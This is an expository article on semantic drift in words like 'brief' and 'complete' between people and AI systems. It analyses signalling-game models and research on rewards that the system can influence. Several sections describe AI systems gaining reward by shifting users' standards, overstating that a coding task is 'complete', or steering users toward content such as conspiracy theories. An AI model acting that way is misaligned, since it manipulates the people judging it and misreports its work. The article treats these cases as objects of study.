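# Semantic drift in the words people and AI systems use to specify preferences

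## What it means for an instruction word to drift

Semantic drift is a change over time in what a word refers to, or in what it causes its hearer to do. Linguists have written about drift in human languages since the early twentieth century. It now also matters in artificial intelligence, because people direct computers in ordinary words. Someone using a chatbot asks for a "brief" summary, a "safe" plan or a "finished" program, then judges the result in similar words. The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue a passage piece by piece. How the model responds to "brief" depends on its training and the conversation so far, not on a fixed definition. Both can change, and so can the way the person uses the word.

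An instruction term is a word used to tell the system what to do, and a feedback term is a word or label used to judge what it did. "Brief" can be either, which makes it a convenient example.

### The case of "brief"

An administrator uses a chatbot to summarise committee papers and always asks for "a brief summary". In the first session the summaries run to about fifty words. Over the following weeks they grow gradually, never enough to make her complain. By the fiftieth session most of them run past a hundred words, and she calls them brief, although she would have called them long in the first session.

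The instruction term and the feedback term have both changed meaning here. The meaning of the instruction term can be defined as the probability of each action given the word, or P(action | word), and the meaning of the feedback term as the probability of each label given the output, or P(label | output). Some invented figures show how the two changes interact.

| Length of summary | Chance the system writes it when asked for "brief": session 1 | Session 50 | Chance the administrator calls it "brief": session 1 | Session 50 |
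|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 words | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 60 to 150 words | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Over 150 words | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The system satisfies the request 77% of the time in session 1 and about 85% of the time in session 50. These figures come from multiplying each length's chance of appearing by its chance of approval and adding up the rows. By the session 1 standard, however, the session 50 summaries would satisfy the request only 35% of the time. This is drift in the AI's favour, a change of meaning that raises the system's measured success without raising its success by the person's original meaning. "Favour" refers only to the score and implies nothing about whether the system has interests.

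People's use of vague words fits the treatment of meaning as a set of probabilities. In *Talker-specificity and adaptation in quantifier interpretation*, Yildirim, Degen and colleagues (2016) showed people bowls of 25 candies, some green and some blue, and asked how likely a speaker would be to describe each bowl with various quantity words. Ratings for "some" and "many" rose and fell gradually with the number of green candies, and the two curves crossed at about 13 green candies. People also differed in how they rated the words for the same bowl.

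Language models differ in the same way. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that an identical request for brevity shortened large models' answers by 60% and small models' by 15%. Models can also give shorter answers in response to words a person would not choose for that purpose. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added an invented word to Google's Gemma model and trained only that word's internal representation, until using it produced single-sentence answers. When they asked the model for synonyms, one it gave was "lack". They then asked the unaltered model to "give me a lack answer", and its average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini, another Google model, the median fell from 37 to 4. The request is close to nonsense to a human reader, but judged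 by its effect on these models, "lack" means something like "brief".

These differences between hearers at one moment are not yet drift, which requires at least two dates and a constant setting. The setting matters because the same length can be brief for one task and wordy for another. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human judgments of AI answers, instructs raters to score length on a five-point scale from succinct to verbose, relative to what the prompt called for, so two answers of the same length can land at opposite ends. If the administrator's committee papers had doubled in length by session 50, a longer summary might still count as equally brief.

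### Games, rewards and training

Much of the evidence on drift comes from games. The basic one is the signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969 and Skyrms (2008) explains plainly in *Signals*. Chance picks a state, a sender sees the state and sends a signal, and a receiver who sees only the signal chooses an act. Both get the same payoff, but only when the act suits the state. In the running example, the state is the kind of summary the administrator wants, the signal is "brief", and the act is the summary.

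Skyrms measures the information in a signal by how much it shifts the probabilities of the states the sender might have seen and of the acts the receiver might take. A signal can carry as much of both kinds of information as possible while the receiver reliably does the wrong thing, so a predictable response to a word does not show that the receiver understood it. If the sender and receiver both reassign the signals in the same way, every payoff in the game stays the same, so nothing in the payoffs favors the old meanings over the new ones.

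A reference game is a signalling game in which the listener must pick out the object that the speaker describes. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) uses one with two pictures, where the speaker knows which is the target.

Their work also illustrates how such systems usually learn. In pretraining, the model learns general patterns of language from a large stock of examples. Fine-tuning then trains it towards a narrower goal, often through reinforcement learning. The system produces an output and receives a numerical score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In the picture game, the speaker received 1 when the listener chose correctly and −1 otherwise. For chatbots, the reward often comes from people's judgments of which answer is better. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*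 (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim in the standard formulation as finding the way of acting with the highest expected sum of rewards over a run of steps.

The administrator's summaries could lengthen without any training. A chatbot's input can include earlier messages, or stored notes on them, so its past summaries can shape the next one. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) describes a loop in which outputs depend more and more on the history of the exchange and less on the current message, while the user feels better and better served. The paper offers a conceptual framework and an imagined scene, but no measurements. It is still useful to distinguish drift within a long conversation from drift through retraining, because an experiment on one may tell us little about the other.

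### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

Lazaridou and colleagues distinguished three ways a machine's language can drift from human language. Structural drift is the loss of ordinary grammar and fluency. One of their speakers, pretrained on image captions and then fine-tuned for reward with no penalty for straying from the language it had learned, produced "it is camping camping". Semantic drift is a change in what a word refers to, as when another speaker used "tree" for the ground. Pragmatic drift is a growing gap between how a person and the trained partner interpret a message, and it can occur even when the message is fluent and true. For example, one speaker said "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, so a human could only guess which one it meant. The listener trained alongside that speaker chose correctly, perhaps because the pair had come to use the sentence for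 a yellow hat or a darker image. Later experiments that train machines to talk to each other have measured all three kinds of drift.

In that game the machine spoke and the human listened. With "brief" the roles are reversed, but the same categories apply. The summaries stay grammatical, so a fluency check would show nothing wrong, but the word's reference shifts from fifty words to a hundred or more. A pragmatic gap opens whenever the system's use of the word changes before the administrator's does, and it closes as hers catches up. By session 50 the two may agree almost perfectly, so a test that compared only them would show no problem, though a colleague who had never used the chatbot would notice the drift at once.

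### Change that people want

Many changes in meaning are harmless or even useful. Conversation partners often develop conventions, ways of using words that each expects the other to follow, and Yildirim and colleagues point to a long line of work on the temporary names people invent for things they mention repeatedly. If the administrator and the chatbot settle on "the usual" for three bullet points and a deadline, she types less. An outsider would not understand the phrase, so by that test alone it looks like pragmatic drift. It differs because the administrator knows what the phrase stands for and can still get something else by asking.

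People also find out what they want by seeing what they get. After a month of fifty-word summaries, the administrator may realise that they leave out the budget figures and that a hundred words suit her work better. Her standard has changed for a reason she could give. Carroll and colleagues note that for some systems, such as educational assistants and therapy chatbots, influencing the user may be the main purpose. So a change in usage is not by itself a fault. It matters whether she noticed the change and whether she would endorse it after comparing the old and new summaries. Neither answer is decisive, because she would be judging the change after her standard had already moved.

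### How drift could favour the system

The simplest way for an instruction word to drift is through reward pressure. Suppose the people who rate summaries penalise a missing fact more reliably than an extra sentence. Longer summaries then score better on average, and training shifts the model's interpretation of "brief" towards the one that is easier to satisfy. This can happen without any change in the raters' standards, because the bias comes from which faults they catch.

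A system's inductive bias could have a similar effect with no such pressure. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some interpretations over others that fit the data equally well. A few uses of "brief" are compatible with many lengths, so the learner falls back on its own habits, which can be very different from human ones. *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (2026) compared the instructions that people and AI models wrote when directing a program's construction in plain language, and found that the human instructions averaged about 18 words and the AI ones about 755. These lengths were unprompted, so they don't show how a model reads "brief", but they suggest that the word's meaning might drift toward longer text. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, go further and assume that people and machines hold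 different concepts even for words they seem to share. This kind of bias raises the system's score only if the person adjusts to it, and otherwise she gets summaries she dislikes.

The remaining possibility is that the system gains by changing what the person rewards. Carroll and colleagues observe that when people's preferences can change, a reward-maximising system may learn to exploit how they change, as it might any other feature of its environment. In the table, a summary of 60 to 150 words has a 40% chance of approval in session 1 and a 95% chance in session 50. If exposure to longer summaries causes that shift, a system trained on the total over all fifty sessions can earn more reward by accepting some early disapproval. The system doesn't need to plan this, because training only has to make the behaviour that earned more in total more likely. People's grading standards can also move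 while they grade, but that separate finding does not establish that any system has learned to move them.

These routes lead to different predictions, so evidence can in principle tell them apart. If raters start noticing extra sentences, drift from reward pressure should stop while drift from inductive bias continues. If a different person is the administrator in every session, a system has much less to gain from reshaping anyone's standard.

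### Whose usage, and when

Anyone who claims that a word has drifted is comparing its present usage with some other usage, and the choice of comparison can determine whether they find drift. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) defines drift as a "gradual, often unnoticed shift away from a baseline condition" towards a state that would not normally arise on its own. Carroll and colleagues say that anyone who alleges influence has to answer the question "relative to what?"

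The administrator's chatbot does badly, at 35%, when measured against the person's own initial usage. That is the obvious baseline, but it has no special authority. Carroll and colleagues imagine that Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later asks it to forget the rule and order her something like a burger. Always obeying her earlier instruction would deny her the right to change her mind, while always obeying her later one would give the assistant a reason to steer her toward preferences that are easy to satisfy.

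Their own measure of influence instead compares the person's standards with what those standards would have become had the system done nothing. This comparison is better suited to questions of cause. Perhaps the committee's business grew more technical that year, and the administrator would have come to want hundred-word summaries from a human assistant too. In that case, only the change beyond a hundred words is due to the chatbot. But nobody can observe what she would have wanted had she never used it, so researchers have to estimate that from other people.

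People also differ in how they use the same word. In a further experiment, Yildirim and colleagues played videos in which a speaker described the ambiguous 13-candy bowl ten times, always with "some" for one group of viewers and always with "many" for another. This was enough to shift what the viewers expected, and the effect was about twice as large when they were asked about "the speaker" they had just watched as when they were asked about "a speaker". A person can therefore learn a particular chatbot's sense of "brief" and leave their usual sense largely unchanged for everyone else. A study that tests only how someone talks to that chatbot may report a change in their language when they have mostly learned the chatbot's habits.

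The language around her also changes. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) recalls the linguist Edward Sapir's observation that human languages drift on their own and that the shifts accumulate in a direction. The gap between an old record of usage, such as a written rating guide, and present speech therefore includes this ordinary change. A comparison group of people who do not use the system, studied over the same months, would correct for that. But Lopez-Lopez and colleagues expect changes in AI users' standards to reach non-users through everyday conversation and advice. If they are right, the comparison group drifts too, and the measured effect comes out too small.

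## A mathematical model of how joint learning can reverse a word's meaning

In *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) use a game with two coloured buttons to work out when two partners who learn together will keep the ordinary meanings of their words and when they will swap them. Any reader of English knows what "push red" means, so the game avoids the arguments people can have about which usage of a word like "brief" is the original.

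### The game

An instructor sees a triangle or a square, each half the time, and sends either "push red" or "push blue". An executor sees only the message and pushes the red or blue button. The right button is red for a triangle and blue for a square. Both players score 1 for the right button and 0 for the wrong one, whatever the message was. This is Lewis's signalling game with English phrases as the signals. Jacob and colleagues had two machines in mind, but the instructor can also stand for a person and the executor for an AI system.

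One number describes each player:

- θ_I is the probability that the instructor names the right button.
- θ_E is the probability that the executor pushes the button the message names.

A player at 1 always uses the words in the ordinary way, a player at 0 always swaps them, and a player at 1/2 might as well toss a coin. The pair succeeds if both players follow ordinary usage or if both depart from it, since two swaps cancel out. The expected reward is therefore

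J = θ_I θ_E + (1 − θ_I)(1 − θ_E).

J reaches its maximum of 1 when both numbers are 1 or both are 0. When both are 0, the instructor says "push blue" on seeing a triangle, the executor pushes red, and they win every round. Jacob and colleagues count a change as semantic drift when the executor's number starts above 1/2 and ends below it.

### Why the words can swap

Each player learns by adjusting its own number in whichever direction raises J. The slope of J is 2θ_E − 1 for the instructor and 2θ_I − 1 for the executor. Jacob and colleagues use half these values, which changes only the speed:

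- θ_I changes at the rate θ_E − 1/2.
- θ_E changes at the rate θ_I − 1/2.

The direction in which each player moves depends only on what the other is doing. The instructor moves towards ordinary usage when the executor usually pushes the named button, and the executor moves away from ordinary usage when the instructor usually names the wrong button. If they start on opposite sides of 1/2, each moves towards the other's usage, and the outcome depends on who crosses 1/2 first.

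To find out who does, let x = θ_I − 1/2 and y = θ_E − 1/2, so that x changes at rate y and y changes at rate x. The sum x + y then grows at a rate equal to itself, and the difference y − x shrinks at a rate equal to itself. With x₀ and y₀ as the starting values,

x + y = (x₀ + y₀)eᵗ and y − x = (y₀ − x₀)e⁻ᵗ.

The disagreement between the players fades, while any joint lean, positive or negative, grows exponentially. If θ_I + θ_E starts below 1, the lean is negative and both probabilities end at 0, with the words reversed (the paper's Proposition 1). The result holds even though probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, because once one player reaches either limit, the other follows. If the sum starts above 1, both probabilities end at 1, which is ordinary usage. If it starts at exactly 1, both end at 1/2, where the messages carry no information and the pair wins half the time.

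Suppose the executor starts by reading the words correctly 60% of the time, but the instructor names the right button only 30% of the time. These rates deviate from 1/2 by 0.1 and −0.2. The sum of the deviations starts at −0.1 and their difference at 0.3, so θ_E crosses 1/2 when 0.1eᵗ = 0.3e⁻ᵗ, at t = ½ ln 3, or about 0.55 in arbitrary units of time.

| Time | θ_I | θ_E | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
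| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 46% |
| 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 53% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 77% |
| 2.33 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The instructor improves slightly at first, because the executor is still right more than half the time. But the instructor started further from the middle, so the executor moves faster and crosses the middle. From then on, each player's swapping reinforces the other's. The success rate rises throughout, so someone watching only the score would see steady progress.

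The starting success rate of 46% is worse than chance, as it is in every case where an executor that starts out reading the words correctly drifts. In terms of the deviations, J = 1/2 + 2xy, which is below 1/2 whenever the players start on opposite sides of 1/2. If both start above 1/2, their starting values sum to more than 1 and the ordinary meanings survive. Proposition 1 therefore shows that an instructor who misuses the words badly enough can reverse a correct executor's reading, but not that two partners who broadly agree on a word will drift from its meaning. If starting points were spread evenly over all possibilities, a quarter of the executors that started above 1/2 would end up reversed.

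### One executor with two instructors

Jacob and colleagues then add another instructor with the opposite task, in which a triangle calls for blue and a square for red. Both instructors send messages to the same executor. For the new instructor, "push blue" is the ordinary message for a triangle.

The notation needs some care here. θ_I1, for the original instructor, and θ_I2, for the new one, both stand for the probability of saying "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square. Perfect ordinary usage therefore means θ_I1 = 1 but θ_I2 = 0. Averaged over the two tasks, the rates are:

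- θ_I1 changes at ½(θ_E − 1/2).
- θ_I2 changes at −½(θ_E − 1/2).
- θ_E changes at ½(θ_I1 − θ_I2).

If the instructors start alike, they pull the executor equally hard in opposite directions, and at first it does not move. The instructors do move, however. An executor above 1/2 rewards each of them for naming the right button for its own task, so θ_I1 rises and θ_I2 falls. Once a gap opens between them, both reward the executor for pushing the named button. The solution, until one of the numbers reaches an end of its range, is

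θ_E = 1/2 + y₀ cosh(t/√2),

where y₀ is again the executor's starting deviation and cosh is a function that starts at 1 and only grows. The instructors' starting usage does not appear in the formula. This is Proposition 2: if θ_E starts above 1/2 and the instructors start alike, the executor keeps the original meaning. With θ_E at 0.6 and both instructors at 0.3, θ_E never drops below 0.6 and eventually reaches 1, although the same executor paired with the original instructor alone ended at 0.

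The swapped code would still earn the maximum reward with both instructors, so the extra task does not make it less rewarding. The ordinary meaning survives because the instructors' influences cancel at the start, which leaves the executor's own bias to determine which code they learn.

That cancellation is a strong assumption. When both instructors start at 0.3, the original one names the right button 30% of the time and the new one 70%, so their errors offset exactly. If the new instructor starts at 0.5 instead, the two are right 30% and 50% of the time. Under the same equations, θ_E then falls from 0.6, passing 1/2 at about t = 1.25, and the words end up reversed. For a chatbot, this suggests that having many users would not be enough to stabilise a word's meaning. It would also matter whether the users' departures from ordinary usage cancel out or lean the same way. Jacob and colleagues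 propose training on many tasks to remedy drift, and also test this with neural networks in a strategy game.

### A person who does not adapt

A person may keep using words as before instead of learning, which in the model means θ_I stays constant. The executor's θ_E then changes at the constant rate θ_I − 1/2. It rises to 1 if the person names the right button more than half the time, and falls to 0 if less than half the time.

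The executor learns to follow the person's majority usage every time rather than in proportion to how often it occurs. If the person is right 70% of the time, the executor ends up always pushing the named button, and the pair succeeds 70% of the time. The executor also learns faster when the person is more consistent. A person who is right 90% of the time moves it eight times as fast as one who is right 55% of the time, and a person who is right exactly 50% of the time does not move it at all.

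| θ_I at the start | θ_E at the start | Result if both learn | Result if only the executor learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.60 | Ordinary meanings | Ordinary meanings |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | Reversed | Reversed |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | Reversed | Ordinary meanings |
| 0.45 | 0.60 | Ordinary meanings | Reversed |

The pair that starts at 0.70 and 0.20 is the most worrying for someone directing an AI system. The person mostly uses the words correctly, and the executor mostly misreads them. If both learn, the person's value falls below 1/2 at about t = 0.80, and they settle on the executor's usage. If the person's usage stays fixed, the executor fully learns the correct meaning by t = 4.

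With 0.45 and 0.60, adaptation has the opposite effect. A person who adapts returns to ordinary usage, while one who doesn't leads the executor to adopt the swapped code. The person may want the executor to do this. For example, to "table" an item means to put it up for discussion in British English and to postpone it in American English. If a British administrator teaches an American-trained assistant to put tabled items on the agenda, the assistant has drifted from American English and learned what the administrator means.

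In these equations, an executor that starts out reading the words correctly can end up reversing their meaning only if the person reverses it more often than not. A person who starts out using the words correctly can end up reversing their meaning only by adapting to an executor that misreads them.

### Who learns faster

Most real pairs fall somewhere between equal learning and a person who never changes. Suppose the instructor learns at speed a and the executor at speed b. The same kind of algebra shows that the outcome depends on the sign of

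√b (θ_I − 1/2) + √a (θ_E − 1/2).

A faster executor gives the instructor's starting usage more weight in the final code, so the slower learner has more influence. For the pair at 0.70 and 0.20, the person's usage survives if the executor learns more than 2.25 times as fast as the person adapts. Doubling both speeds does not change the final code.

Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication*, found a similar pattern in neural networks. They varied how often each speaker and listener updated after a round of a signalling game, and found that relative learning speed strongly affected the resulting language, while absolute speed did not matter. The networks invented their codes from scratch, so the experiment could not show whose existing meaning survives. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026) applies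 the idea by setting the receivers' learning rate at three times the sender's, so that the sender's code stays stable and the receivers conform to it.

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) reach a similar division of labour in a different way. In their game, a human sees a preference that can change from round to round, an assistant sees only what the human does, and both receive the same reward. They measure how far the pair falls short of the best fixed pair of strategies. Part of that shortfall depends on how often the human's plan changes and how well the assistant keeps up, so they design the human's strategy to switch rarely and the assistant's to adapt quickly. The shortfall grows more slowly if the two agree beforehand on a code for announcing a change of plan. Their efficient algorithms guarantee only about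 63% of the best total reward in the long run, and they prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more under a standard assumption about computational difficulty. They also fix the sequence of preferences before play begins, so the assistant cannot influence what the human wants.

These designs are for ideal players, and in practice people may not be the side that adapts more slowly. Yildirim and colleagues found that viewers changed what they expected of a speaker after watching ten descriptions. A chatbot whose training has finished may not change at all between versions, apart from what it picks up within a conversation. In the model, a machine that learns nothing from the exchange has a constant θ_E, and the human instructor's usage moves to match the machine's.

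### Luck and larger vocabularies

The equations describe smooth, average learning, whereas real partners learn from individual wins and losses. *Learning to signal*, by Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, analyses the same two-signal game with chance included. The sender has an urn of coloured balls for each state, and the receiver has one for each signal. Each player chooses by drawing a ball from the relevant urn, and after a win puts it back with another of the same colour. If every urn starts with one ball of each colour, the pair's success rate is certain to approach 100%, and each of the two possible codes emerges with probability 1/2.

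Extra balls in the urns at the start can represent existing knowledge of English. They change the odds of each code emerging but don't determine which one does. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) extends the analysis to any number of states and signals, and its proofs also cover uneven starts. Every stable code has some chance of emerging, including the reversed one. So two players who both begin with ordinary usage could still lose it through a run of early luck, which can't happen under the smooth equations. Such a run should matter much less if the players' urns start with many balls, as they might after long training on ordinary text.

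With more words, the pair can also settle on a worse code. Hu and colleagues prove that learning can end with several signals for one state while several other states share a signal. For example, "brief" and "short" might both come to mean a fifty-word summary, while "full" covers both a two-page summary and a ten-page one. If the three lengths are equally common, the pair succeeds two-thirds of the time, even though it has enough words to distinguish all three. The two-button model cannot produce this outcome because, as Jacob and colleagues point out, its single number per player builds in the assumption that different messages should lead to different actions.

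The model also cannot produce a gradual change like the one in the administrator's summaries. Small misreadings near ordinary usage shrink under its equations, so a gradual shift in the meaning of "brief" from fifty words to a hundred requires some pressure that the model leaves out.

### What the reward leaves open

Skyrms's point that payoffs do not favour the old meanings has a parallel in modern language models. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and training often scores only the answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that such training sets no limit on how far a model's language can depart from human language, whereas training on a fixed set of examples does. They add that the reward permits drift but does not by itself cause it.

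Their experiments support this. They trained three small models on school mathematics problems, using either answer-only rewards or worked examples, and then had other models guess the final answer from part of the written reasoning. The Llama and Gemma models' reasoning was harder to follow after reward training. The Qwen model's was not, and about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop once it had answered. Separate reward-trained runs of Llama and Gemma also had more trouble following one another's reasoning than runs trained on examples did, which suggests that the same reward had led them to use language differently. However, legibility is an imprecise measure of changes in word meaning, because it can also fall when grammar breaks down.

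The model does not show that the AI gains from drift. Both players in the button game always receive the same score, even after the words have swapped meanings, and drift in the AI's favour would require interests that can conflict. An instructor who sees a triangle and says "push blue" still gets the red button, but a newcomer who says "push red" and means it gets the wrong button every time. The reward depends on which button the executor pushed, not on the instructor's opinion of it, so the game has no feedback term whose meaning could drift.

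## When an AI system gains from changing what words mean

An AI system and its user can have different goals, unlike the players in the button game. Suppose the administrator has a coding agent build a booking form for her committee rooms, and the agent reports that the work is "complete". She wants to rely on the form exactly as far as it works. But the agent's training rewarded high ratings from users, and users tend to rate a job more highly when they believe more of it is done. The agent therefore scores better if she slightly overestimates how much is done.

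### How much a biased report can convey

Economists' standard model of this situation is the signalling game in Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), in which the sender and the receiver prefer different actions. The messages don't directly affect either player's payoff, and nobody can check them. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in a survey of the same title, set out the simplest version, in which the state t is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

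Let t be the share of the booking form that works and a the share the administrator treats as working. Her payoff is −(t − a)², which is highest when a = t. The agent's payoff is −(t + b − a)², which is highest when a = t + b, meaning she overestimates the share by the bias b.

Exact reports can't last under these payoffs. If she took every figure at face value, the agent would do best to add b to it. If she then learned to subtract b, the agent would do best to add more. Coarse categories can last, though. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, the sender reveals only which of several intervals t falls in, and the receiver acts on the midpoint of that interval. A sender exactly on the boundary between two intervals must find both midpoints equally good, which makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it. Since the lengths add up to 1, the shortest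 of N intervals has length

(1 − 2N(N − 1)b) / N.

This must be above zero, so the largest possible number of distinct messages is the largest N for which 2N(N − 1)b is below 1.

| Bias b | Value of 2N(N − 1)b | Distinct messages | Her typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.84 for N = 7, 1.12 for N = 8 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 for N = 2, 1.2 for N = 3 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | 1 for N = 2 | None that informs | 0.29 |

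(The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.)

With a bias of 0.01, the lowest of the seven intervals is about 0.02 long and the highest about 0.26, so reports become less precise as the work gets better. With a bias of 0.1, there are only two intervals, which meet at 0.3. The agent calls the form "complete" if more than 30% of it works, and "incomplete" otherwise. The administrator treats a "complete" form as 65% working and an "incomplete" one as 15% working. An agent whose form is exactly 30% working would do best if she treated it as 40% working. Both of her responses miss that by the same amount, so the agent does equally well with either word. When the bias reaches 0.25, only one message remains. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) gives the bias thresholds for two, three and four messages as 1/4, 1/12 and 1/24.

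The agent does not gain from making "complete" less precise. The administrator knows what the word covers and discounts it accordingly, so she is right on average. With a bias of 0.1, the agent's average loss is about 0.041, compared with 0.010 if it could commit to honest reports. In *Modeling Strategic Communication*, a lecture on this research, Crawford (2017) describes the vagueness as a by-product of the sender's incentive to lie, which leaves both sides worse off than a commitment to the truth would.

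The model describes equilibrium, not change over time. One can compare a pair in equilibrium with a bias of 0.01 to another with a bias of 0.1, but, as Blume and colleagues point out, equilibrium analysis alone doesn't show how, or whether, players reach an equilibrium. As in the button game, the payoffs don't favour the ordinary meanings of words. Dean (2017) remarks in the lecture slides *Cheap Talk* that the names of football teams would work just as well. Even when the two sides' interests are identical, there is always an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message.

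The result changes when the sender can prove its claims. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) describes games in which a sender can document the state and cannot lie about it. If every sender wants to look as good as possible, the one with the best work proves it, the next best then has a reason to do the same, and so on, until any sender who stays silent can be assumed to have the worst work. If the administrator can run a full set of tests on the booking form, "complete" should keep a firmer meaning there than it would for, say, a literature search she cannot check.

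### Listeners who believe too much

A sender can gain if the receiver discounts its messages too little, as people in experiments do. Crawford describes a study by Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2010) in which a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a number from 1 to 5, and a receiver then chose a number from the same range. The receiver did best by matching the true number, while the sender did best if the receiver overshot it by 0, 1 or 2, depending on the condition. When the sender's ideal was an overshoot of 2, the receiver ignored the message and chose 3 in the only equilibrium. In practice, senders exaggerated but their messages were still correlated with the true number, and receivers believed them more than they should have. The chosen number was usually above the true one.

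Crawford attributes this to people reasoning only a few steps ahead. A sender who expects to be believed adds b to the truth, and a receiver who expects that subtracts b. A sender who anticipates that discount adds 2b, and most people stop within about three steps. These steps occur in a person's reasoning rather than over time, but if experience moved people from one step to the next, the result would look like inflation: senders would make bolder claims of "complete", and receivers would discount them more. Senders would gain only while receivers discounted too little.

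Stock ratings are an example from outside the laboratory. Merrill Lynch rated shares from 1 for "buy" to 5 for "sell", and also wanted business from the firms it rated. Crawford writes that its best-known internet analyst gave no internet stock a 4 or a 5 between 1999 and 2001. An investor who knew this could have read a 2 as a warning, but one who relied on the ratings' stated meanings would have overpaid.

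Language models can also act as the adviser. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tests how honest they are when their assigned preferences differ from the user's, using the equilibrium limit as a benchmark. A model that conveys many more distinctions than the limit allows is revealing more than a strategically self-interested adviser would.

### When the judge can change

Crawford and Sobel's players have fixed preferences, but Carroll and colleagues study what happens when a system's actions can change the preferences by which someone judges it. An ordinary decision problem for a machine has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. Their version adds θ, the person's "cognitive state", which includes anything that affects how the person evaluates things, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Taking action a in state s changes the state to s′ and θ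 to θ′ with probability T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), and earns the reward R_θ(s, a, s′). The same person can therefore score the same summary differently on different dates. If no single way of acting is best under every θ the person could reach, the problem is "normatively ambiguous", and someone has to decide which θ counts.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes them at first, so the first exposure scores −100. It also turns him into a believer, so each later exposure scores 100. If the system adds up Bob's reactions as they occur, its total is positive from the third exposure onward. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks have roughly this objective, because each click reflects the user's state at that moment.

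They also prove a more general result for simple cases where the person has two possible reward functions and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the best long-run average reward after the switch is higher than the best available without it, then over a long enough period every optimal way of acting causes the switch.

That condition is stricter than it may look. In the invented figures for "brief", summaries under 60 words are approved 95% of the time in both session 1 and session 50, so a system that could always write them would gain nothing by shifting the administrator's standard. It would gain only if short summaries had a drawback for it, for instance if she also marked it down for the facts they leave out.

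A shorter training horizon, meaning that training counts fewer future steps, removes some of these incentives but can create others. Clickbait pays at once and costs trust later, so a system that looks one step ahead will choose it and one that looks further may not. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare eight objectives, which differ in whose judgment counts:

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main difficulty |
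|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards moving the person to an easier standard |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in old views |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have held without the system | Gives up on improving them, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, if the system leaves their natural course unchanged | May leave the system little to do |
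| Myopic reward | The person's now, one step ahead | Still allows clickbait, and limits ability |
| Privileged reward | One that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
| ParetoUD | All that the person could come to hold, each of which must find the system no worse than inaction | Often permits only inaction |

They liken the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare finished answers, to the final-reward objective. Under that objective, a system can gain by persuading its judges, by any method that works, before they give their verdict. Initial reward looks safer, but they illustrate a problem with it using an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life. A system that serves his initial ambition turns him into someone who rates the result badly at every step.

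The administrator's two scores fit this scheme. The 85% in session 50 is based on her standard at that moment, as in real-time reward, and the 35% is based on her initial standard. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of their eight objectives either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be much use, even if the designer knows exactly how the person's judgments will change.

### A change of taste or a change of meaning

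So far, none of this is specifically about words, because θ combines everything behind a rating. The administrator could approve of a hundred-word summary for at least three reasons: she has come to like longer summaries, she now counts a hundred words as brief, or she didn't notice the length.

To isolate the second reason, we split θ into p, her preferences among summaries, and m, her use of the label, which is the P(label | output) of the opening example. Drift in the AI's favour through her feedback term then works through m, and holding p fixed shows how much of a rise in the system's score comes only from her changed use of the word. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) defines a preference as a mental process that produces a sense of liking or disliking. Under that definition, a change in which summaries she would call brief is not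 by itself a preference change.

A thumbs-up can't distinguish these cases, but two tests together could. In one, she chooses between a fifty-word and a hundred-word summary without anyone mentioning brevity. In the other, she says which summaries are brief when nothing depends on the answer. Suppose that in session 1 she chose the fifty-word summary and called only that one brief. The results in session 50 would then mean:

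| | Still chooses 50 words | Now chooses 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| **Calls only 50 words brief** | No change | Changed preference |
| **Calls both brief** | Changed meaning | Both changed |

She would have to take both tests on both dates. Franklin and colleagues note that people judge the same object differently when they compare it with an alternative than when they judge it alone, so a mismatch between her choices and her labels in session 50 might have been there from the start.

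The instruction term needs its own measurement. In Carroll and colleagues' framework, her request would be part of the state s. The measurement would compare how the system handles the same request, about the same papers, on two dates.

### Training chatbots on user ratings

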